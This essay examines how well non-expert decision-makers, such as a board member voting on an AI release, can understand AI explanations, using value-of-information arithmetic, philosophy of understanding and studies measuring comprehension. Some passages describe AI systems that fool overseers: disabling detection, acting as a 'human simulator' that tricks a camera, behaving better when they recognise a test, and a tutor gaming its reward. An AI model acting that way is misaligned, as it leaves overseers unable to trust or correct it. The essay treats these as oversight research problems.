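# Explaining a technical subject to a non-expert who must make a decision: what limits it, how to measure it, and when it is enough

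## Explaining, understanding and deciding: the basic terms

Ministers, judges, investors and company directors regularly decide on technical matters they could not work out for themselves. They depend on an explainer, a person or AI system that knows the subject and tries to convey it. How well this works has become a pressing question for AI companies, because these decisions are now often about AI systems and the explainer is often an AI system too.

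Suppose a company has built an AI system and wants to release it. One of its board members, who made her career in retail and has no technical training, must vote on the release. The testers have handed over several hundred pages of results on how often the system helped with a simulated break-in to a computer network, how often it did something its operators had forbidden, and whether it behaved differently when it had signs that it was being tested. She can't understand these results alone and has no engineer of her own to ask, so an AI explains them and answers her questions for as long as she likes. Then she votes to release the system, hold it back, or release it with limits on who may use it. A vote that is too lenient or too strict would do some harm.

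### Understanding, checking and trusting

Suppose the explainer tells the decision-maker that the system is safe enough for business customers. She might come to understand why that claim holds, get a way to check it, or get a reason to trust whoever makes it. These are three different things, though people often treat them as one, and a household example shows the difference.

A heating engineer tells a homeowner that her boiler is giving off carbon monoxide. He may explain that a bird's nest is blocking the flue, so the exhaust cannot escape and the flame gets too little oxygen to burn the gas completely. If she follows this, she understands why the claim is true and can work out things he never mentioned, such as that a new burner will not help while the nest is there, and that a gas fire sharing the flue may be dangerous too. She could instead put a carbon monoxide alarm next to the boiler.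 If it sounds, she has checked the claim without learning why it is true. Or she could switch the boiler off because she trusts the engineer, based on facts about him rather than the boiler: he holds a licence, would lose it for inventing faults, and earns nothing from the repair.

In practice she will combine them. To rely on the alarm, she has to understand what it measures and trust the firm that made it. But each can fail while the others work. The alarm detects gas today, but she can't use it to predict whether the problem will come back. Nor can she tell from the licence when the engineer is mistaken.

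Checking works best when something is hard to produce but easy to verify. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike took up an example from his audience: a valid digital signature is hard to generate without the secret signing keys, but anyone can verify it. He then made the much bolder claim that academic research, including AI alignment research, has the same property. The board member could ask a second firm to confirm that the testers ran every test they list. Whether those tests resemble what customers will do with the system is a matter of judgement, and no procedure can settle it as conclusively as one can verify a signature.

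### The terms

An explanation is what the explainer gives: words, diagrams, worked cases and answers to questions. Understanding is what the listener has afterwards if the explanation worked. It means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on each other well enough to answer new questions about it, which takes more than knowing isolated facts. Suppose the board member remembers that the system refused nearly all requests for help with a break-in, and a colleague asks whether this would still hold for customers who connect the system to their own email and files. She can't answer from the refusal rate alone. If she has also grasped that the testers gave the system no outside tools, and that tools open new routes to misuse, she can reply that the tests do not cover those customers.

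A non-expert is someone who has to decide on a technical matter and could not work it out or check it unaided. The term does not imply a lack of intelligence, and it is relative to the subject, so a surgeon who sits on a board is a non-expert when the board votes on AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in much the same way for the participants in a type of experiment it proposes. These participants understand the task and make an honest effort at it, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the participants did. A board member has no such experts to tell her after the vote whether she got it right.

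An oversight decision is a human decision to approve, stop, limit or correct an AI system or its work. Her vote is one, and so is an engineer's click on "accept" when an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) proposes a change to a program. Even the engineer's decision is demanding. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an effective approver has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, follow the agent's plan over many steps, and remember the agent's goal and what it has already done. The paper also says that current interfaces do not support people in doing all this.

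*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy an advanced AI system, or to withhold it, without sufficient understanding. It lists four things the decider has to understand: the decision, the frame around it, the system in its context, and the justification for calling it safe enough. For the board, these would roughly be what the vote commits the company to, which options and costs are under consideration, how these particular customers will use the system, and why anyone thinks the tests are adequate.

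Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and call approving AI-written output without comprehension meaningless. This seems too strong as a general rule, because the homeowner who acts on her alarm has approved or rejected something for a good reason while comprehending very little of it. The claim is more convincing where no alarm exists, which is the usual situation with a new AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it does not specify well how much they must understand.

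### Explaining a subject and explaining an AI system

An explainer may have to convey a subject, such as how a disease spreads. Each sick person infects some number of others. That number falls as more people become immune, and the outbreak shrinks once the number drops below one. Textbooks cover this subject, so people can check an AI's explanation against them. A doctor can also point out errors, and next month's case counts will provide further evidence.

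Explaining an AI system's own behaviour is a different job. The listener wants to know why the system refused one request and carried out another, and what it will do with a request nobody has tried. No textbook covers a system that is three weeks old. Few people outside the company can dispute the account, and if the system is explaining itself, its faults may also distort the explanation.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using conversation for this second job. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, estimates what its user knows and teaches accordingly, and the user in turn comes to understand the model better. The paper compares the model to a teacher who expects others to judge her by how much her students understand. It accepts that conversation may sacrifice completeness, which makes the method less suitable for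 high-stakes safety decisions about models that might deceive, such as the board's vote.

She needs both kinds of explanation. A lesson on network security would not show her whether this system helps attackers. She would also need an accurate account of how the system behaves, which would mean little to her if she did not know what an attacker could do with its help.

### Where the question came from

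Research on AI safety encountered this problem in how developers train AI systems. In a common method, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they rated highly. The rating *R*(*a*) that an overseer gives to an action *a* can reflect only what she notices and understands about that action. A flaw she cannot see does not lower the rating, so training does not discourage it, and if the flaw makes the action look better, training favours it. Her understanding can therefore limit the quality of the supervision, however capable the system becomes.

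Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), worked on this difficulty in the 2010s under the name informed oversight. His aim was for the overseer to know every particular thing the AI knows. In one of his examples, an AI paints for someone who wants original pictures. That person may be unable to tell from the canvas whether a picture is original, and would have to know which earlier works went into it. In another, an AI protects its owner from attack and gets a high reward whenever the owner sees no sign of one. Such an AI searches for actions that lead the owner to conclude "I wasn't attacked", and one such action is disabling the means of detection.

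More observation does not solve this by itself. The wiki entry *informed oversight* describes showing the overseer the AI's thought processes along with its action, so that she can use all the information the AI has. But she must then understand something about how the AI's thinking is organised. Christiano made a similar point about security, that a person may watch every bit that crosses a network connection and learn almost nothing from it.

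A simpler remedy is to give a low rating to anything the overseer does not understand. Christiano objected that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an AI that may never take them loses much of its value. He imagined an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with an argument about physics that the overseer cannot follow. She can approve it and see what happens, or she can keep refusing, which rules out many things the AI could do for her. He also objected that actions do not divide neatly into those we understand and those we don't, because any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that she does not.

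An overseer who hears an AI explain its reasons is in the same position as the board member. Christiano thought such explanations would help only in part. Sometimes the overseer needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and an AI arguing for its own proposal has no incentive to give one. This problem motivates debate, in which a second AI argues the other side. Some of what an AI has learned also consists of complicated regularities in its training data that no hint can convey.

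In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by what a camera will show, but some plans fool the camera. The goal is to train the AI to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there, but people can only supply training answers for cases they understand. Training may produce either an honest system or a human simulator, because both give the same answers in those cases. A human simulator answers with what a human would believe from the evidence shown, even when the AI itself knows better.

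"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines a strategy in which AI assistants teach humans to label harder cases correctly. It assumes for the sake of argument that, among other things, the assistants are honest and do their best. A network learns through an automatic process that adjusts it until its predictions fit the data, and the report objects that nothing guarantees explanation and human-style science can reach the same knowledge with a comparable amount of computation. The report suggests that an AI able to explain why a protein folds a certain way might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold. If so, some of what an AI knows may be impractical to teach, and the overseer has to trust an honest answer instead.

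The wider field is called scalable oversight, meaning methods that are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the term originally meant, in 2016, making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight during training. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues had defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both concerns: the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating behaviour that people can hardly follow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) refers to a "human (or otherwise weak) evaluator", so the overseer may now be a weaker AI.

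When the rating is handed to another AI, a person still has to judge whether the arrangement worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the case of a system that was produced by such a method and then appears to its human overseer to misbehave. The system may be misbehaving, or the overseer may have missed something that it understands.

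Much of this work looked ahead to machines beyond any expert's comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume alone will make human oversight fail well before then. They cite Anthropic's report that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. On that scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. They note that the definition does not require the person to understand the output. An engineer who would need a week to read the code but has only an hour is close to being a non-expert for that hour.

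So people with far more training than the board member now face the same difficulty. How good can an explanation be for someone in her position, if the explainer has unlimited patience and skill and she has an ordinary mind? How could she or an observer tell whether it had worked, when she may wrongly feel that she has followed everything? And is a partial understanding enough for her to decide on, since she will not become an expert before the vote?

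## How much understanding a decision needs

How much the board member needs to understand depends on how she would vote without the explanation and how much harm a wrong vote would do. Decision theory, the study of choosing when outcomes are uncertain, combines the two in the value of information. This is how much the explanation reduces the expected loss of the best decision she can make. The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

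In symbols, *S* is the true state of the AI system, *X* is what she learns from the explanation, *d* is a vote, and *L*(*d*, *S*) is the loss that follows from the vote. A rule *r* assigns a vote to each thing she might learn. Then

*V*(*X*) = min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *S*)] − min over *r* of E[*L*(*r*(*X*), *S*)]

where E stands for the expected value. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply this definition to people who decide with an AI's advice. They point out that *V* is never negative. She could always adopt the rule of ignoring the explanation and voting as she would have anyway, so the best rule does at least as well as that.

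### The vote in numbers

Suppose for now that she can only release the system or hold it back, and that there is a 10% chance it has a serious fault. Releasing a faulty system means a loss of 100, in whatever unit the board uses to compare harm with money. Holding back a sound one means a loss of 5 in business. The other two outcomes involve no loss. If she knows only this, releasing has an expected loss of 10 (10% of 100) and holding back has an expected loss of 4.5 (90% of 5), so she should hold back.

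Suppose the AI now explains the test results, and with its help she spots 90% of faulty systems but is wrongly alarmed about 20% of sound ones. She holds back the systems that alarm her and releases the rest. Out of 100 such systems, ten are faulty and she releases one of them, for a loss of 100. Ninety are sound and she needlessly holds back 18, for a loss of 90. The total loss is 190 over 100 votes, or 1.9 per vote, so the explanation is worth 4.5 − 1.9 = 2.6 per vote.

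If she spots only 60% of the faults, she releases four of the ten faulty systems. Those four cost 400 and the false alarms still cost 90, so her expected loss is 4.9 per vote. She would have done better to hold back every system without listening to anybody, which loses 4.5 per vote. She breaks even when she spots 64% of the faults, because missed faults then cost 3.6 per vote and false alarms 0.9.

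It may seem odd that an explanation can do harm when the value of information is never negative. The weaker explanation does contain information: when it leaves her unworried, the chance of a fault has fallen from 10% to 5.3%. But with these costs, releasing is the better vote only if the chance is below 4.8%. The best use of the weaker explanation is therefore to hold back anyway, which makes its value exactly zero. She does harm by acting on reassurance that is real but too weak for the decision. (With the better explanation, the chance falls to 1.4%, and she is right to release.)

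Amin and colleagues separate these two parts. They prove that, for a family of loss functions that includes squared error, the benefit a person gets from an AI equals the value its information would have to someone who used it perfectly, minus a penalty for misusing it. In the board's vote, that value is 0 and the penalty is 0.4.

A decision-maker can misuse an explanation by counting the same evidence twice. In a medical example from the same paper, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and they rely on different evidence, the chance is 83.1%, so information that is nearly worthless alone can be decisive in combination. But if both have looked at the same X-ray, the second flag adds little. Similarly,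 a board member who skims a test report, finds it reassuring, and then hears an AI summarise it in reassuring terms may feel that she has two pieces of evidence when she has only one.

Another reason to separate the information from what she does with it comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which proves that an explanation computed entirely from the facts of a case and a model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Similarly, if the AI works only from the several hundred pages of results, its explanation would add nothing for a perfect reader of those pages. It helps the board member because she is not a perfect reader. Its value depends on how it affects her votes, so the same explanation may be worth 2.6 to one director and harm another.

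The 90% therefore depends on more than the explanation. She can miss a fault because the tests did not reveal it, because the explainer left it out, or because she did not follow. In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard, who helped to found decision analysis, already allowed for "incompetence or mendacity or both" in the source of the information (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*).

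### When she can stop learning

If she spotted every fault and had no false alarms, her expected loss would be zero, so perfect understanding is worth 4.5. The explanation that lets her catch 90% of faults is worth 58% of that, though she is still far from being an expert.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well an ideal reasoner could do with a partial explanation. The task was to judge whether someone had trained a language model on toxic comments. Each explanation listed the one to five most important "features", which are patterns that a separate program finds in a model's internal activity. The best achievable performance rose until the list had three features, which provided about 96% of the attainable value, and then levelled off. The judges did less well and were still improving at five features, which suggests that they weren't using all the information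 in the shorter lists. However, another AI simulated these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a person would reach the plateau.

How good an explanation has to be depends heavily on the situation. In every row of the table, a needless delay counts as a loss of 5 and the explanation raises a false alarm for 20% of sound systems. The last column gives the share of faults she must spot before following the explanation is better than ignoring it.

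| Chance of a serious fault | Cost of releasing a faulty system | Best vote without an explanation | Share of faults she must spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Hold back | 64% |
| 10% | 1,000 | Hold back | 96% |
| 10% | 20 | Release | 45% |
| 50% | 100 | Hold back | 96% |
| 4.8% | 100 | Either | 20% |

When a bad release does ten times as much damage, the explanation that was worth 2.6 leaves her worse off than no explanation. When it does only a fifth as much, even the explanation that lets her spot 60% of the faults is worth having. The last two rows vary the chance of a fault, which changes the balance between the options. At 50%, the case for holding back is so strong that only an excellent explanation should overturn it, and if she can't get one, she may as well vote without listening. At 4.8%, the two votes are equally good, so any explanation that alarms her more often about faulty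 systems than about sound ones helps.

The reasoning so far treats one loss of 100 as being as bad as twenty losses of 5, which is wrong for a company that one bad release would bankrupt. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes measures for people who care about risk, such as the most they should pay for the information.

Understanding is sufficient when learning more would rarely change the decision for the better, but changes should count by their value as well as their frequency. In the example, she still gets 19 votes in 100 wrong with the 90% explanation. Eighteen are needless delays and one is the release of a faulty system, but that release costs more than all the delays together. Further lessons could save her at most 1.9 per vote. If another month of study would cost the company more than that, she understands enough to vote today.

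What she learns also matters. Howard imagined a company that bids for a contract without knowing either its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. With the probabilities he chose, learning its exact costs would raise its expected profit by less than 4%, while learning the competitors' lowest bid would double it. Similarly, a lesson on how neural networks learn may not affect the board member's vote, while ten minutes on what the testers left out could reverse it.

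In a follow-up paper, Howard calculated that learning its costs would lower the company's earnings in 7 of 32 cases, although it would raise them on average. Similarly, a worthwhile explanation can lead to a bad vote, so any test of decision quality has to cover many decisions.

### Can a false model give her understanding?

So far we have judged understanding only by the votes it produces. Philosophers have asked what ideas a listener must hold to understand a subject, and whether those ideas must be true.

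Very few accounts of understanding require every belief to be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out, that would deny understanding to an expert who was wrong about one minor detail, and we commonly say that one person understands a subject better than another. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand a subject while holding false beliefs about its central points. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that such a person can have some degree of understanding. Her examples include a child who thinks that humans descended from apes, when in fact humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child is wrong on the central point but has grasped more than someone who denies that humans evolved. Copernicus wrongly believed that the earth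 moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory was still a great advance on the one it replaced.

Elgin calls the useful cases felicitous falsehoods. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist but helps scientists understand real gases. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, holds that a model ought to leave some features out, not only because our minds are limited but also because too much information hides the patterns that matter. Linda Zagzebski, whose position the encyclopedia also describes, stresses how hard the truth can be for the learner. The usual figure for how fast objects fall ignores the pull of everything except the earth, but for most purposes we understand more by believing it than by struggling with the far more complicated truth.

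Alison Hills describes understanding by what a person can do. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. She can also do this in similar cases that nobody has explained to her. People have these abilities to different degrees, so understanding can be partial. Unlike Elgin, who tolerates falsehood, Hills holds that you cannot understand why something is so if it is not so.

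Duncan Pritchard also ties understanding to truth. A man who thinks an arsonist burned down his house, when faulty wiring did it, does not understand why it burned down. Pritchard argues that the ideal gas law, though not strictly true, is no counterexample, because scientists can use it as an idealisation without believing it and so need have no false beliefs about gases. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, a review of Elgin's book in the journal *Mind* (2020), goes further and argues that her own account mishandles what false claims contribute to science.

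These views lead to different conclusions about the board member. Suppose the AI tells her that without outside tools the system can only talk, and that talk cannot break into a computer network. This is false, because a system that only talks can write an attack program for a customer to run, or a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. But suppose also that, for this company's customers, nearly all the danger does come from tools. She then votes to release the system with tools switched off, and an expert would have voted the same way.

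Elgin could say that the model is true enough for this purpose and gives the board member some understanding. She has only some of the abilities Hills describes. She can explain her vote in her own words and say what is wrong with letting customers connect the system to their email. But she would see no danger in a customer who wants to run the system's programs by hand, and part of the reason she gives for her vote is wrong. It would matter to Pritchard whether she believes the model or knows it is a simplification.

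She votes the same way whether she believes the model or knows that it is simplified, so the difference has no effect on the expected loss from this vote. Her understanding can therefore be sufficient without being true in every part. The difference matters once the customer with the programs turns up, because she has a reason to ask whether the model still holds only if she knows that it is simplified. An explainer can give her that reason with one sentence about what the model leaves out, and I see little excuse for omitting it.

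One objection to views like Elgin's is that if false beliefs can amount to understanding, a coherent delusion might too. The value of information resolves this objection, at least for decisions. Suppose a director holds back a faulty system because she thinks its name is unlucky. Her decision is right this time, but she would have held back a sound system with the same name. Her belief does not help her tell faulty systems from sound ones, so its value is zero. By contrast, the simplified model about tools leads to different votes on systems that differ in danger. In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) likewise requires that a useful falsehood share features with the relevant facts, and that theories containing it have testable consequences.

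### Options and outcomes that nobody has listed

The most serious objection to this calculation is that it assumes someone has already listed all the possible votes and everything that might be wrong with the system. *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a graduate student in operations research, argues that decision analysis tends to assume a "small world" in which the model is complete and unbiased, but that in a choice such as a career, specifying the options is probably harder than picking one. Non-experts are especially exposed to this problem because they may not know enough to notice that something is missing.

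A small omission can cancel the benefit of a good explanation. Suppose that, alongside the faults she can spot 90% of the time with the good explanation, there is another kind that causes an equal loss but that the tests don't cover and the AI never mentions. If it occurs independently of the first kind, a 3.4% chance of it cancels the entire gain of 2.6, because she releases 73 systems in 100 on the explanation's reassurance and any of them might have the unlisted fault.

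More information about the listed items does not necessarily help. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for someone who is unaware of some events, even if she has the right probabilities for the events she knows about and understands her actions and their payoffs. Suppose a director has never heard that an AI system can recognise a test and behave better during it. When the refusal rate rises from one version to the next, she takes this as good news. A better-informed director would want to know whether the system had become safer or had become better at recognising tests.

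The list of possible votes may also be incomplete. The numbers so far leave out a limited release, which the board could also choose. Suppose the loss from a limited release is only 10 if the system is faulty, because few customers have it, and 2 if it is sound. Without any explanation, the expected loss is 2.8, against 4.5 for holding back. Hearing that this option exists therefore reduces her expected loss by 1.7 before she learns anything about the system. With the good explanation, her expected loss is still 1.9, so the explanation's value drops from 2.6 to 0.9. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, proves a related result for people who are unaware of some states of the world rather than some of their options. In that case, the value of becoming aware and the value of information add up to a constant, so the larger one is, the smaller the other.

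The best reply to the objection is that she can allow for unlisted faults without identifying them. She can ask how likely such a fault would have to be to change her vote, which was 3.4% in the calculation above. She can then ask how often earlier systems that passed similar tests turned out to have a serious problem nobody had tested for. If it was one in ten, she should not release this one without limits, however reassuring the explanation. If it was one in a thousand, she can set the worry aside. She can also favour votes that keep the damage small whatever the cause. With a 3.4% chance of an unlisted fault, a limited release has an expected loss of about 3.0, compared with about 4.3 for either holding back or following the explanation.

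I find this convincing for doubts she can put a rough number on. It is much weaker for a new kind of system, because there may be no earlier releases to count. A limited release also keeps the damage small only if its limits work against faults nobody has thought of. As a more formal precaution, Guo and colleagues suggest valuing an explanation across a whole class of decision problems when it is unclear which one applies. That helps if the board disagrees about how bad each outcome would be, but someone still has to list the states the system might be in.

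She also can't discover a missing option by doing the arithmetic. If nobody had told her about limited release, she could have done every calculation correctly and still have settled for 4.5 when 2.8 was available. She needs a knowledgeable source to tell her about such options, and in her case that source is the same AI whose explanation she is trying to judge.

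## How to measure whether an explanation worked

The calculation for the board vote was based on the board member spotting 90% of faulty systems after hearing the explanation. If the true figure is 60%, she would decide better without the explanation. Researchers have several ways to test people who have heard an explanation. The easiest ones record how the listener felt about it or what she remembers, which may have little to do with how she will vote.

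### Asking the listener

The simplest measure is a rating, in which the listener scores how clear the explanation was or how well she understood it. A rating records her impression, so confident wording or a conclusion she already liked can raise it without teaching her anything. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with performance. In the study, 200 people saw explanations of how a simulated AI system classified curves on a graph, and some explanations pointed partly to the wrong place. In the group with the least accurate explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted its decisions only slightly better than chance. With fully accurate explanations, 59% agreed. Ratings rose somewhat with performance when the explanations were fully accurate (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but in most cases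 barely did when they were not. So a board can't rely on ratings to reveal a bad explanation.

In a recall test, the listener repeats what she heard. This can reveal an explanation that failed completely, because someone who has forgotten that the testers gave the system no outside tools can't consider this when she votes. But a listener can pass by memorising figures such as the refusal rate without knowing which customers they apply to.

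In teach-back, the listener explains the matter in her own words. Doctors use it to check that patients have understood their instructions. It tests whether she can give a coherent account, so a fluent speaker can pass by rearranging the explainer's sentences, and someone who has learned something she can't put into words can fail. Baer and colleagues had participants predict 20 of an AI's decisions and asked them what pattern it used. In the group given fully accurate explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 decisions correctly, but only 12 of them described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two saw none. A correct description was still good evidence in that group, since 12 of the 14 people who gave one had also predicted well. It was weaker evidence in the group given slightly inaccurate explanations, where only 8 of the 17 who gave one had predicted well.

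Someone also has to grade the answers. Two graders working independently disagreed on 27 of the 200 descriptions, even though each was only a few sentences long. A board member's account of why a system is safe would be longer and harder to grade. The questioner can make it harder for her to rely on paraphrase by changing a detail halfway through, for instance by asking what she would conclude if the testers had given the system internet access.

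### Tests with right answers

A concept test is a multiple-choice test in which the wrong answers are common misconceptions. Developers usually choose the central ideas with the help of experts, then interview students to learn their misconceptions and how they word them (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016, *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*). A physics student who thinks that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving will find that belief among the answers. Students who think that learning science means memorising definitions and formulas tend to do badly on these tests.

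A concept test for the board might ask what a 98% refusal rate for harmful requests, measured without outside tools, implies for customers who connect the system to their email. The correct answer is that the measurement doesn't show what the rate will be for those customers. Wrong answers could include that it will also be 98%, or that it must be slightly lower. An explainer that has seen the questions can invalidate the test by coaching board members on the answers. Writing a good concept test also requires research on what learners get wrong, and nobody has done that research for a system that is three weeks old.

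Her score afterwards doesn't show what she learned, because she may have known some of the answers already. The learning gain takes care of this by subtracting her score on an equivalent test before the explanation. But someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so in 1998 the physics education researcher Richard Hake divided the gain by the largest gain possible. With scores in per cent, the normalised gain is

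*g* = (after − before) / (100 − before)

If the board member scores 40% before the explanation and 70% after it, she has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so her normalised gain is 0.5. Hake called a gain below 0.3 low and one above 0.7 high. Teachers could compare their own courses with his data, which covered more than 6,000 students of introductory mechanics, according to *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026). All the lecture-based courses had low gains, most courses with more active participation had medium gains, and no course had a high gain.

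The formula corrects too much for some purposes. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% has a normalised gain of 0.125, while someone who goes from 80% to 90% has one of 0.5, although both learned the answers to the same number of questions. Nissen and colleagues compared normalised gain with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores, on tests taken by 4,551 students in 89 American courses. They concluded that normalised gain favours groups with high scores at the start. They also cite a study in which men seemed to have learned more than women by this measure and by no other. (Earlier work on individual students' gains had found a bias in the opposite direction.)

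The formula has worse problems with losses. A fall from 40% to 30% counts as −0.17, but a fall from 90% to 80% counts as −1. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out that any fall from a perfect score counts as infinitely bad. If a perfect score stays perfect, the formula divides zero by zero.

These losses can distort the result for a whole group. Suppose one director goes from 40% to 70% and another from 90% to 80%. Their individual normalised gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. But their average score rose from 65% to 75%, a normalised gain of 0.29. The explanation therefore appears to have harmed the board if we average the individual gains, and helped it if we calculate the gain from the average scores. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) gives the calculation from average scores as Hake's official definition, but adds that many researchers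 average the individual gains instead. In most classes the two results are within 5% of each other, but on a board of eight, one director's unusually poor score has more effect on the result.

Cohen's *d* doesn't produce infinite values, but it exaggerates effects in small samples, so it isn't ideal for a board either. With so few people, listing each member's scores before and after the explanation is more informative. No gain score shows whether the questions a board member now gets right are the ones that bear on her vote.

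A transfer test uses problems that the explanation didn't cover. It comes closest to the definition of understanding as the ability to answer new questions, but a problem can be new only on the surface. Suppose a director has learned that connecting the system to email is dangerous. Asking her about connecting it to a calendar tests very little. A harder question is about a customer who doesn't connect the system to anything but manually runs the programs it writes. A director who believes that all the danger comes from tools would get the calendar question right and this one wrong, so a transfer score depends heavily on who chose the problems.

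A delayed retention test repeats the questions weeks or months later to measure what the decision-maker has retained, although her answers may also reflect what she has read since or her memory of the questions. How much retention matters depends on the decision. She needs it if she has to judge incident reports about the system for the next two years, but not if she votes this afternoon and never deals with the system again.

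Researchers rarely use these more demanding measures on AI tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies, published up to August 2026, of tutors built on large language models. Of the 88, 77 evaluated how the tutor taught, for example whether it found the student's mistake and gave useful guidance. Thirty-four reported some later effect on the learner or the task, but only ten of those measured whether people learned anything, and one of the ten tested transfer or delayed retention by the review's strict criterion. Many of the studies that didn't measure learning never set out to show it, so these counts aren't failure rates.

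Adak and colleagues conclude from the human studies that such tutors can teach, depending on how the tutor structures its help, how engaged the learner is, and when the learner is tested. Good conversation is not enough, since a tutor in one study they describe made learners more engaged but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading.

Measuring the wrong thing does more damage when developers also train on it. Adak and colleagues report that a tutor gave away more of the answers when developers rewarded it for how quickly simulated students solved the problem. Similarly, a company that trained its explainer on directors' ratings would get one that directors like, but would have no reason to expect the directors to vote better.

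### Predicting what an AI system will do

When the subject is an AI system's own behaviour, researchers can ask the listener to predict what the system will do in new cases. Her accuracy is called the system's simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, she sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a different input. The board member's questions are mostly counterfactual, because she has test results for one set of conditions but her customers will use the system in others.

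The experiment by Baer and colleagues tested forward simulation. Each curve wandered at random, except for one short stretch with an added peak or valley. The simulated AI put curves with a peak in class A and curves with a valley in class B. Because the random parts had bumps of similar size, people could not tell by eye which stretch determined the class. The explanation was a coloured band marking that stretch, as real explanation software marks the parts of an image or text that influenced a model. For one group of about 50 people, the band covered exactly the right stretch. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%.

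Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap of the marked stretch with the right one | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People given explanations that were 70% accurate scored close to chance, and even less accurate explanations made no meaningful difference. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% accurate was too uncertain to interpret. With fully accurate explanations, the average score of 69% is misleading because few people scored near it. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored at least 80%, while many of the rest stayed near 50%. In the two groups with the least accurate explanations, nobody scored above 75%. If a board heard an explanation like the best one, about half its members might understand it well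 and the rest hardly at all.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes the main result more trustworthy. But their classifier was far simpler than a real AI system. Every group also got some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. People predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

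The benefit also ranged from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of two, depending on how the researchers had written the related questions. Anyone can therefore make an explanation look useful by choosing questions that favor it.

People can also predict an AI system well without learning anything about it. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who knows the answers can predict 90% of its outputs by assuming it is always right. A fair test therefore compares people who received the explanation with people who did not, and includes many cases in which the system gets things wrong. Similarly, if a system refuses 98% of harmful requests, a director who predicts that it will refuse all of them will be right 98% of the time but miss every case the board is worried about.

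### Deciding when the explainer may be wrong

The most direct measure is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. A test that covers many decisions and weights each mistake by its severity shows how much the explanation reduces the expected loss. But a listener can also score well by following recommendations without understanding them. If an AI is right about 90% of systems, a director who always votes as it recommends will be right 90% of the time, and she will approve every faulty system it calls safe.

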